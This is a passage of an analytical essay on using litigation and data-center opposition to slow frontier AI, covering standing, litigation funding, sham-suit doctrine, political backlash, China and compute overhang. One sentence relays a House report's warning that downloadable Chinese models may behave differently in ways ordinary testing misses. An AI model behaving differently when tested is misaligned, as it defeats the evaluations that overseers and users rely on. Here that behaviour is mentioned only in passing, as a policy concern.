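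State attorneys general can sue more easily because they act on behalf of the public and usually don't need an injury of their own. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. In October a group of eight states sued OpenAI over similar harms, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Someone who wants AI slowed might therefore achieve more by persuading one attorney general than by paying for several private suits.

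### Who can sue under the other laws

| Law | Who can usually bring a case | Who usually can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | The owner of an exclusive right in the work | Someone who bought only the right to sue |
| Antitrust | Someone hurt by a loss of competition | Someone hurt by competition itself |
| EU data protection | A person whose data the company uses, or a qualified nonprofit | A critic with no connection to the data |
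| NEPA | A user of the affected place who commented on the review | Someone whose only loss is money |
| Zoning | A nearby owner or resident | A distant opponent |

Righthaven, a Las Vegas company founded in 2010, tried to get around the copyright rule. It took assignments of newspaper articles, mostly from the owner of the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and sued more than 200 bloggers and website operators who had reposted them. Many paid a few thousand dollars to settle. Then a judge unsealed Righthaven's contract with the publisher, which showed that the publisher had kept every right except the right to sue. Judges dismissed the cases, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2013 that Righthaven had never owned the copyrights. By then a receiver was selling the company's assets to pay the legal fees of a man it had sued.

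A donor could avoid Righthaven's mistake by buying copyrights outright. As the real owner, the donor could sue AI developers and refuse to license the works or settle for any amount of money. But fair use and judges' preference for narrow remedies would remain just as much of an obstacle.

Antitrust plaintiffs must show that their loss comes from whatever makes the conduct illegal. In Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat (1977), bowling alley owners complained that a large company had bought failing competitors and kept them open. The Supreme Court threw out their damages because they had lost money to increased competition. Someone who thinks AI companies compete too recklessly would also be complaining about too much competition. The subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement fit the rule much better because they complained about reduced competition.

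In Europe, people can authorize a nonprofit to file a complaint about the use of their data, and some countries let consumer groups sue without naming individuals. When Remmelt Ellen proposed suing AI companies in 2023, Europe had just introduced class actions, but they covered only consumers, not artists and writers suing over their work. American privacy plaintiffs must prove more. In a suit over Google's Gemini, the plaintiffs listed sensitive data that the chatbot "could have" accessed but none that it had, according to Inside Class Actions. The judge added that they could remove the risk by turning the feature off.

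The Congressional Research Service explains that under NEPA, a person who uses the affected land needs to show only that the agency could conceivably change its decision after a better study. That is much easier than proving that a court order would make AI safer. The December 2026 permitting law also requires plaintiffs to have raised the issue in their comments.

Neighbors can also enforce some pollution laws through citizen suits, after first notifying the government. Phillis (2026), in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*, describes four pending federal cases in which this right is being challenged, including the NAACP's suit over xAI's gas turbines. xAI argues that the Constitution leaves such enforcement to the president and federal agencies. The Justice Department supports xAI, adding that a shutdown would harm national security because the turbines power AI for the military.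 David Adelman, a law professor in Texas, would once have given the constitutional argument almost no chance but now thinks it could succeed. Even if xAI wins, people could probably still bring lawsuits under state law and many procedural challenges.

### Paying for someone else's lawsuit

Paying for a stranger's lawsuit was long a crime in England, called maintenance, or champerty if the backer took a share of the winnings. The law was meant to stop powerful people from using the courts to harass their enemies. England abolished both crimes in 1967, and many American states have dropped or narrowed their versions.

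In the United States, donors who fund lawsuits for a political cause have more protection than investors do. In NAACP v. Button (1963), the Supreme Court stopped Virginia from using such rules against the NAACP's school desegregation lawsuits, because the First Amendment protects litigation for a political cause. In 2002, an English court likewise refused to make donors to a politician's failed libel suit pay the winner's costs.

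Peter Thiel's funding of the case against Gawker shows how much a backer can achieve. In 2007 Gawker published an article saying that Thiel was gay. In 2012 it posted part of a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and Thiel secretly spent about $10 million on suits against the company, including Hogan's. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million. Gawker filed for bankruptcy that June and closed its main site in August. Hogan later settled for $31 million. His lawyers had dropped a claim that Gawker's insurance might have covered, which made more sense as a way to hurt Gawker than as a way to get Hogan paid.

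Thiel's method worked because the $140 million verdict was more than Gawker could pay. That sum would be about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public. A backer who wanted to stop a frontier developer with damages would need a verdict hundreds of times larger, or an injunction.

Ellen hoped that lawsuits against AI companies could use millions of dollars in donations. If the first $85,000 came in, Ellen planned to hold further money in a dedicated account and recruit a panel of legal experts. The only offer in the public discussion of the proposal was $500 from Kerry Vaughan, who mainly wanted to reward Ellen's willingness to criticize the AI safety community. Another commenter doubted that suing companies would cause less conflict than working with them, and would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march. No lawsuit is known to have come from the request.

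Copyright suits multiplied anyway, because lawyers took the cases for a share of the winnings. A suit that asks only for a halt produces no money to share, so donors matter more in such cases. The four nonprofits' suit asks only for a halt, and one of their lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit law group. Their suit is much closer to what Ellen had in mind than the copyright class actions are.

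No general federal rule requires plaintiffs to reveal who is paying for their case, but some courts have their own rules, including two that could affect safety donors. Since 2017, the federal court in San Francisco, where many AI copyright cases are pending, has required class-action plaintiffs to name anyone funding the case. New Jersey's federal court has required disclosure since 2021, even when the funder wants a result other than money.

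### The plaintiff decides when to settle

A backer who pays for a case does not control it. Under the ethics rules for American lawyers, the client decides whether to settle, and a lawyer may not let whoever pays the bill interfere with the lawyer's judgment. In a class action, the judge must also approve the settlement. The EU's rules on consumer group actions forbid funders from unduly influencing a settlement in ways that harm the consumers.

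Some investors negotiate for more control over the lawsuits they fund, which can lead to disputes with the plaintiff. Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, put $140 million into price-fixing claims by the food distributor Sysco and then blocked settlements it thought were too low. Sysco sued Burford in 2023, then transferred the claims to a Burford company to resolve the dispute. A federal judge in Minnesota refused to let that company replace Sysco as the plaintiff in the cases there.

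A donor who wants delay can avoid much of this conflict by choosing a plaintiff who also wants it, such as a nonprofit founded to oppose unsafe AI. But those plaintiffs have the most trouble establishing standing. An illustrator can easily show an injury but is also the plaintiff most likely to accept a license fee.

### When motive matters

Suing for an ulterior reason is generally lawful if the claim is sound, but bringing a baseless claim to cause delay is not. The leading case is Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures (1993). A hotel in Palm Springs rented movies on videodisc to its guests, and Columbia and other studios sued it for copyright infringement. The hotel countersued, claiming that the studios' case was a sham meant to stifle competition.

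The Supreme Court set out a two-part test. A lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. If it is, the court asks whether the plaintiff was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, "as opposed to the outcome of that process". The studios had lost their copyright claim, but the law was unsettled and they had reasonable grounds to sue, so their motive didn't matter.

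The second part of the test comes close to describing obstruction litigation, but a court reaches it only if the claim is hopeless. Federal judges disagree about the copyright claims against AI developers, so those claims are not hopeless. The test also comes from antitrust law, so it is mainly a risk to companies that sue their rivals rather than to charities.

Someone who files many suits faces a slightly different test, at least in the western states. In a 1994 case, a steel company and its contractor accused construction unions of filing lawsuits and permit objections to punish them for using nonunion labor. The federal appeals court in San Francisco asked whether the unions had sued without regard to the merits. The unions had won 15 of 29 suits, so the court rejected the sham claim. An activist group that sued over every data center permit would be in a much weaker position if it lost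 nearly all its cases.

Lawyers who file baseless claims risk sanctions. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that it has a reasonable legal basis and that its purpose is not to "cause unnecessary delay". Read literally, the rule might cover a sound claim filed to slow AI. But the federal appeals court in San Francisco allows sanctions for a complaint's improper purpose only if the complaint is also frivolous, though some other courts leave room for exceptions. A lawyer also gets 21 days to withdraw a challenged filing before the other side can ask for sanctions, so the threat is strongest against people who persist with a claim they know is hopeless.

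Abuse of process, a claim under state law, is similarly narrow. In 1986 the California Supreme Court considered a developer's claim that opponents had sued over environmental review to extract a payment. The court held that merely filing or continuing a lawsuit, even for an improper purpose, is not abuse of process. The party that sued must also misuse some power of the court, for instance by having property seized to force a concession on an unrelated matter.

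Motive can still affect a case that nobody calls a sham. In a copyright case, a judge may consider why the plaintiff sued when deciding whether the loser should pay the winner's legal fees. A judge weighing an injunction might doubt that a licensing dispute is urgent if the person funding the lawsuit doesn't care about licensing.

Defendants can try to uncover the motive behind a lawsuit by demanding documents during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Messages between a plaintiff and a funder usually have less protection than messages between a plaintiff and a lawyer. In a 2014 case against the equipment maker Caterpillar, a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the plaintiff had given up attorney-client privilege for material it showed to possible funders, although the judge still protected legal analysis prepared for the lawsuit. Some defendants wouldn't need discovery.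 OpenAI's lawyers, for example, could read about the goal of restricting AI scaling on the fundraising website where Ellen published it.

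## What the tactic could cost the cause of AI safety

The sharpest critics of Ellen's 2023 proposal were people who also feared a catastrophe. They doubted that lawsuits would slow AI companies much, and they thought that by trying, safety advocates could lose things that would be hard to win back, such as the goodwill of people inside the companies and the willingness of both political parties to listen.

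### Friends inside the companies

One critic had no objection to protests or to campaigning for a government moratorium, but argued that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic employees and convince them that safety advocates weren't acting in good faith. That might be worth it if the suits could prevent a disaster, but the critic expected them to be only a minor nuisance.

Ellen answered that friendly relations had not slowed the companies. Safety advocates had helped start some of them, and the companies went on to train ever larger models. Ellen preferred the methods of animal welfare groups, which publicize a company's failings, draft binding commitments for it and keep raising the pressure. The critic agreed that the old approach had depended too much on insiders, but wanted to combine outside pressure with friends inside the companies who could direct it.

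Insiders matter more now than they did in 2023. More than 1,200 of them signed the July 2026 appeal for a framework that could slow AI. Rank-and-file employees have also organized the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to counter the industry's political money, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. They spoke up after years of copyright suits against their employers, so those suits evidently didn't silence them. But authors and publishers brought those suits, and employees might react differently to a case that safety advocates had financed to waste their company's time.

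### Becoming one party's cause

Bernie Sanders's plan for a national halt to data center construction divided safety advocates in March 2026. One writer, who wants a treaty against superintelligence, thought a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because existing sites would keep running and companies would spend their money on research instead. The writer worried more that voters would associate AI safety with left-wing populism and weak environmental arguments, and that opponents could then dismiss every later proposal to regulate AI in the same way. The writer thought the best outcome was for the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail.

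In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge also warns that the bill could make safety a "left" issue, though Purser says it might instead push Republicans to think harder about AI. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill, but his written statement began with the environment and electricity prices and mentioned AI safety last.

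Another safety advocate made the opposite case in June. The writer had been campaigning for Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Data centers had become so unpopular, the writer argued, that safety advocates would do better to join the opposition than to praise data centers while asking the same voters to support technical regulation. The writer didn't think a moratorium was good policy but would accept parts of one in return for influence over it. A county drafting a ban, for example, could add a clause against releasing untested AI models there. The state might well overrule the clause, but people would have to ask what an untested model is.

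Many people oppose data centers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a proposed data center in one small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, which was in London in February 2026. The petition drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

Polls give little support to the fear that this opposition belongs to the left. In a summer 2026 survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), majorities of both parties opposed new data centers in their area and wanted more AI regulation:

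| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

Republicans and Democrats were already further apart on regulating AI than on data centers, so joining the opponents of data centers wouldn't obviously make safety more partisan. Some Republican politicians have also moved toward opposing data centers. Texas governor Greg Abbott said AI companies "dug their own grave," according to Tech Brew, weeks after he paused new power approvals for data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina has supported a moratorium in her state. Humans First, a group that organizes people worried about AI, recruited the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer to reach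 conservatives, and she became its chair in April (Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*).

The label could still stick in Congress, where the moratorium bill's sponsors are on the left. Brookings reports that most Republicans and many Democrats in Congress resist slowing AI because they fear losing the lead to China.

### What the allies would settle for

Safety advocates have little influence in the coalition they would be joining. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls them "a very junior partner," because environmental and labor groups have more members and larger lobbies. When the coalition has to choose among its members' goals, it will probably not choose safety.

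Royalties could satisfy many artists, and cheaper electricity could satisfy many opponents of data centers, but neither would make a dangerous model safer. One critic of Ellen's plan thought only an indefinite global pause on frontier AI would meet both groups' demands. Ellen replied that artists want to be asked for consent as well as paid, and that most would rather not see large models trained on their work at all. The largest case so far supports the critic, since the authors who sued Anthropic accepted $1.5 billion and the company kept training models.

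Ellen's defender compared the alliance to an environmental group that helps neighbors fight a coal plant they merely find ugly. The comparison works only if new sites are hard to find. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but disputes most environmental complaints about data centers, says that when one county rejects a data center, others are usually competing for it. He estimates that frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.

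But moving a data center might not satisfy its opponents either. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near one, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew finding that living near an existing or planned site has little effect on people's views. Most opponents therefore can't simply want the building somewhere else, which makes them more durable allies than the coal plant's neighbors.

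Most of their reasons are still not about catastrophe. Masley notes that when a pollster let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few mentioned anything resembling AI safety. The organizers interviewed for *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) complained about water, power and secret deals between companies and county officials. One of them, Taylor Frazier McCollum of Maryland, also saw a ban as "a bit of leverage" over the companies.

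Other allies want to drop the subject of superintelligence. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that the fight over data centers obscures the growing power of AI companies. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* urges organizers to campaign against concentrated wealth and to avoid "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence."

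### Slowing only the firms that can be sued

A lawsuit binds only companies within a court's jurisdiction, and the burden falls most heavily on those that obey. xAI trained models in Memphis for about a year on gas turbines that had no air permits, while a company that applied for permits first would have had to wait. Restrictions can also push projects into other countries. Purser cites Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

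People who worry about this usually point to China. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that Chinese models whose files anyone can download were four months behind. That month, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described China as closing the technology gap. By late November the trend seemed to have turned. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

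Opposition to data centers might cause delays of 8 to 53 days, on the more plausible assumptions in the earlier estimate. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a 53-day delay would use up 44 percent of a four-month American lead or 19 percent of a nine-month lead, and an 8-day delay would use up 7 or 3 percent. So the tactic probably wouldn't eliminate the lead unless it worked far better than the evidence suggests. The 4.8-month delay estimated under harsher assumptions would eliminate a four-month lead.

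Chinese developers might slow down too, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, slowing American frontier development would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. The chairmen who led the investigation are Republicans who want to build up American open models, so they had some reason to stress the copying.

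License fees or scarce computing power that made American models more expensive would send more customers to Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have used Chinese models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The House report lists low cost as one of the main reasons for such choices. Anyone can download these models, which then cannot be recalled. The House report also warns that they may behave differently in ways that ordinary testing misses. Safety advocates who raised American prices without slowing frontier development would therefore make things somewhat worse.

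### Stored-up progress

A halt may also let progress build up. If chipmakers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods while nobody can build data centers, companies could use all those chips and methods at once when the halt ends. AI researchers call this buildup an overhang.

Suppose compute would normally double every year. A halt lasts T years, and afterwards the industry needs c years to get back to where it would have been. During the catch-up, compute grows by this factor:

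2^(T + c)

If a one-year halt were followed by a three-month catch-up, compute would grow 2.4-fold in those three months instead of the usual 1.2-fold. Safety researchers would have three months to study changes that would otherwise have taken fifteen.

Nobody has tested this on a real halt in AI construction, and several things would soften the jump. Chipmakers would make fewer chips if customers had nowhere to put them, and new sites would still have to wait for electricity. Scarcer compute would also slow the experiments that produce new ideas. But shortages also push engineers to use compute more efficiently, and Purser argues that long-lasting export controls have had this effect in China.

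A delay can't store up more progress than it held back. An eight-day delay followed by the same catch-up would mean growth of 21 percent in three months instead of 19 percent, a difference nobody would notice. The overhang is a serious objection to a national moratorium but a weak one to scattered county bans. A permanent cost, such as a license fee for training data, stores up little progress because it is never lifted. Even after a long halt, the time gained could be worth the faster catch-up if governments used it to write and enforce safety rules.

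### Losing in court

Losing a case can leave the law worse than before. One reader of Ellen's plan thought that Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, had weakened the agency by bringing weak cases against technology companies and losing them. Ellen called this a strong point and promised careful preparation. An early suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion contained technical mistakes, such as describing its pictures as mosaics of other people's work.

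The harm from a loss depends on which court rules and on what ground. The judge who dismissed Tamlyn Hunt's case against OpenAI found only that Hunt lacked standing, and that ruling doesn't bind other judges. A loss for the four nonprofits in a California appeals court could do more damage, because the state's attorney general enforces the same unfair competition law. If the court held that building dangerous AI isn't an unfair business practice, the ruling would also weaken the attorney general, who has far more resources than the nonprofits.

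Lawmakers can do more damage than judges. The 2025 and 2026 limits on environmental lawsuits also restricted tribes and neighbors who had never sued to cause delay. If Congress responded to a wave of obstruction suits by shielding AI developers from private claims, people harmed by AI systems could lose the ability to sue.

### The industry's political response

The AI industry's largest political network is Leading the Future, a set of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network started in August 2025 with around $100 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger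 safeguards.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026. More than a quarter of that went to Alex Bores's primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry largely avoided contested races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

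Obstruction did not cause this spending, which safety advocates would have faced even if they had never sued anyone. Leading the Future's main target was the co-author of a safety law, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. If anything, the unpopularity of data centers made the spending less effective. Safety advocates do worry about one side effect. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, warns that conspicuous spending has led some candidates to avoid talking about AI altogether.

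Efforts to override state AI laws have a similar history. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, and in July the FTC proposed a statement that federal law overrides some state rules. As of the end of November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

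Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, came closest to a compromise. Their June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to most safety laws. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and her party takes control of the House in January.

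Companies can also use lawsuits against safety laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the rewrite, but a state government, like a pipeline company, may change its plans rather than wait for a verdict.

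### Has the backlash helped safety rules?

Masley fears that data center moratoriums will use up the public's interest in AI regulation. Voters may see a ban as the toughest possible stand against AI companies and think a politician who supports one has dealt with AI. Anyone who then proposes rules for the models themselves would be asking for a second AI law.

In the Annenberg survey, the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. So the backlash neither weakened nor strengthened support for regulation. But interviews ended on July 19, five days after New York's statewide pause and before the one in Texas, so the survey couldn't show whether voters lose interest once they have won a pause.

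AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) asked likely voters about a data center in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57 percent would keep it out and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38 percent would keep it out and 47 percent would allow it. The wording may explain much of the change, since few people turn down safeguards that have no downside for them. If the result holds up, it suggests that communities might accept data centers in return for rules on AI models. People who want safety rules would benefit from that bargain, but those who want delay would lose many allies once the rules passed.

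Brad Carson, who runs Public First's advocacy arm, has used the backlash to warn the White House that if it doesn't get its light national rules, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." The quote is from a Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Even a moratorium that will never pass may make moderate regulation look more acceptable.

### Compared with direct routes

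| Route | What success would bring | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction litigation | Days or months of delay | The work moves or resumes, with no new safety rules |
| Safety statute | Duties for every developer the law covers | Heavy lobbying, and federal override of state laws |
| Lawsuit over actual harm | Damages, or an order against the harmful conduct | Usually comes after the harm |
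| Treaty | Limits on developers in several countries | Slow to negotiate and hard to verify |

Critics on the left make this comparison too. Purser's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, 2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that does not produce oversight of AI. Purser would rather Congress tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers and fund a safety institute that can require tests of frontier models.

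Ellen argued in 2023 that company lobbyists would dilute any statute, whereas the most a company could do about a lawsuit was avoid losing it. The record since then supports Ellen on lobbying, but lawsuits have been easier to dilute than Ellen thought. Companies have settled them, limited them to narrow remedies and outlasted plaintiffs, without help from Congress.

Speed doesn't clearly favor either side. One of Ellen's critics offered to donate if any case against the companies was likely to finish within 6 to 12 months. None of the large cases finished that quickly. Ellen replied that governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A suit over actual harm can be as slow as a copyright case, but each stage puts evidence about dangerous AI before a judge and the public, which a dispute about zoning notices does not.

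Lawsuits are cheap compared with election campaigns. Ellen's first request was for $40,000, and Public First spent about 375 times that on the Bores primary. A safety group could afford both, but it has much less of legislators' attention, and a campaign about water and noise can take up a hearing that might have been about testing AI models.

Obstruction can also make a treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors could find frontier training runs fairly easily today, because they need a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat. Masley points out that pressure to scatter computing into smaller buildings, or even into space, would make frontier training runs harder to find.

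### Saying what the lawsuit is for

Masley's main objection is that safety advocates would be tricking people into an alliance if they repeated popular claims about data centers that he considers false or badly misleading, particularly claims about water use. Advocates also need a reputation for accuracy to be heard at all, because their claim that AI could end civilization sounds far-fetched. He says he knows of no safety group that spreads the false claims.

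A lawsuit with a hidden motive can still rest on a true complaint. An illustrator whose pictures a company used for training without permission has a real grievance, whoever pays the lawyers. Disclosing the motive would rarely defeat such a case, though the company's lawyers would certainly quote the disclosure.

Openness would help most with the people whose trust critics worry about losing. An employee who learns that a copyright case was secretly meant to slow their company has reason to feel deceived, and so does an illustrator who learns it during settlement talks. If both know from the start, the employee can disagree with the tactic without doubting the advocates' good faith, and the illustrator can refuse the money. Ellen suggested giving artists money with no strings attached, partly to ease the hostility between safety advocates and people who work on AI's present harms. A donor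 who did that would have nothing to hide, but could not control whether the artists settled.

Secrecy may not last, since discovery can expose a funder's messages. The four nonprofits that sued in November were open about their motive, so they have to persuade the judge that the danger is real. A plaintiff who complained only about copying could have avoided that.
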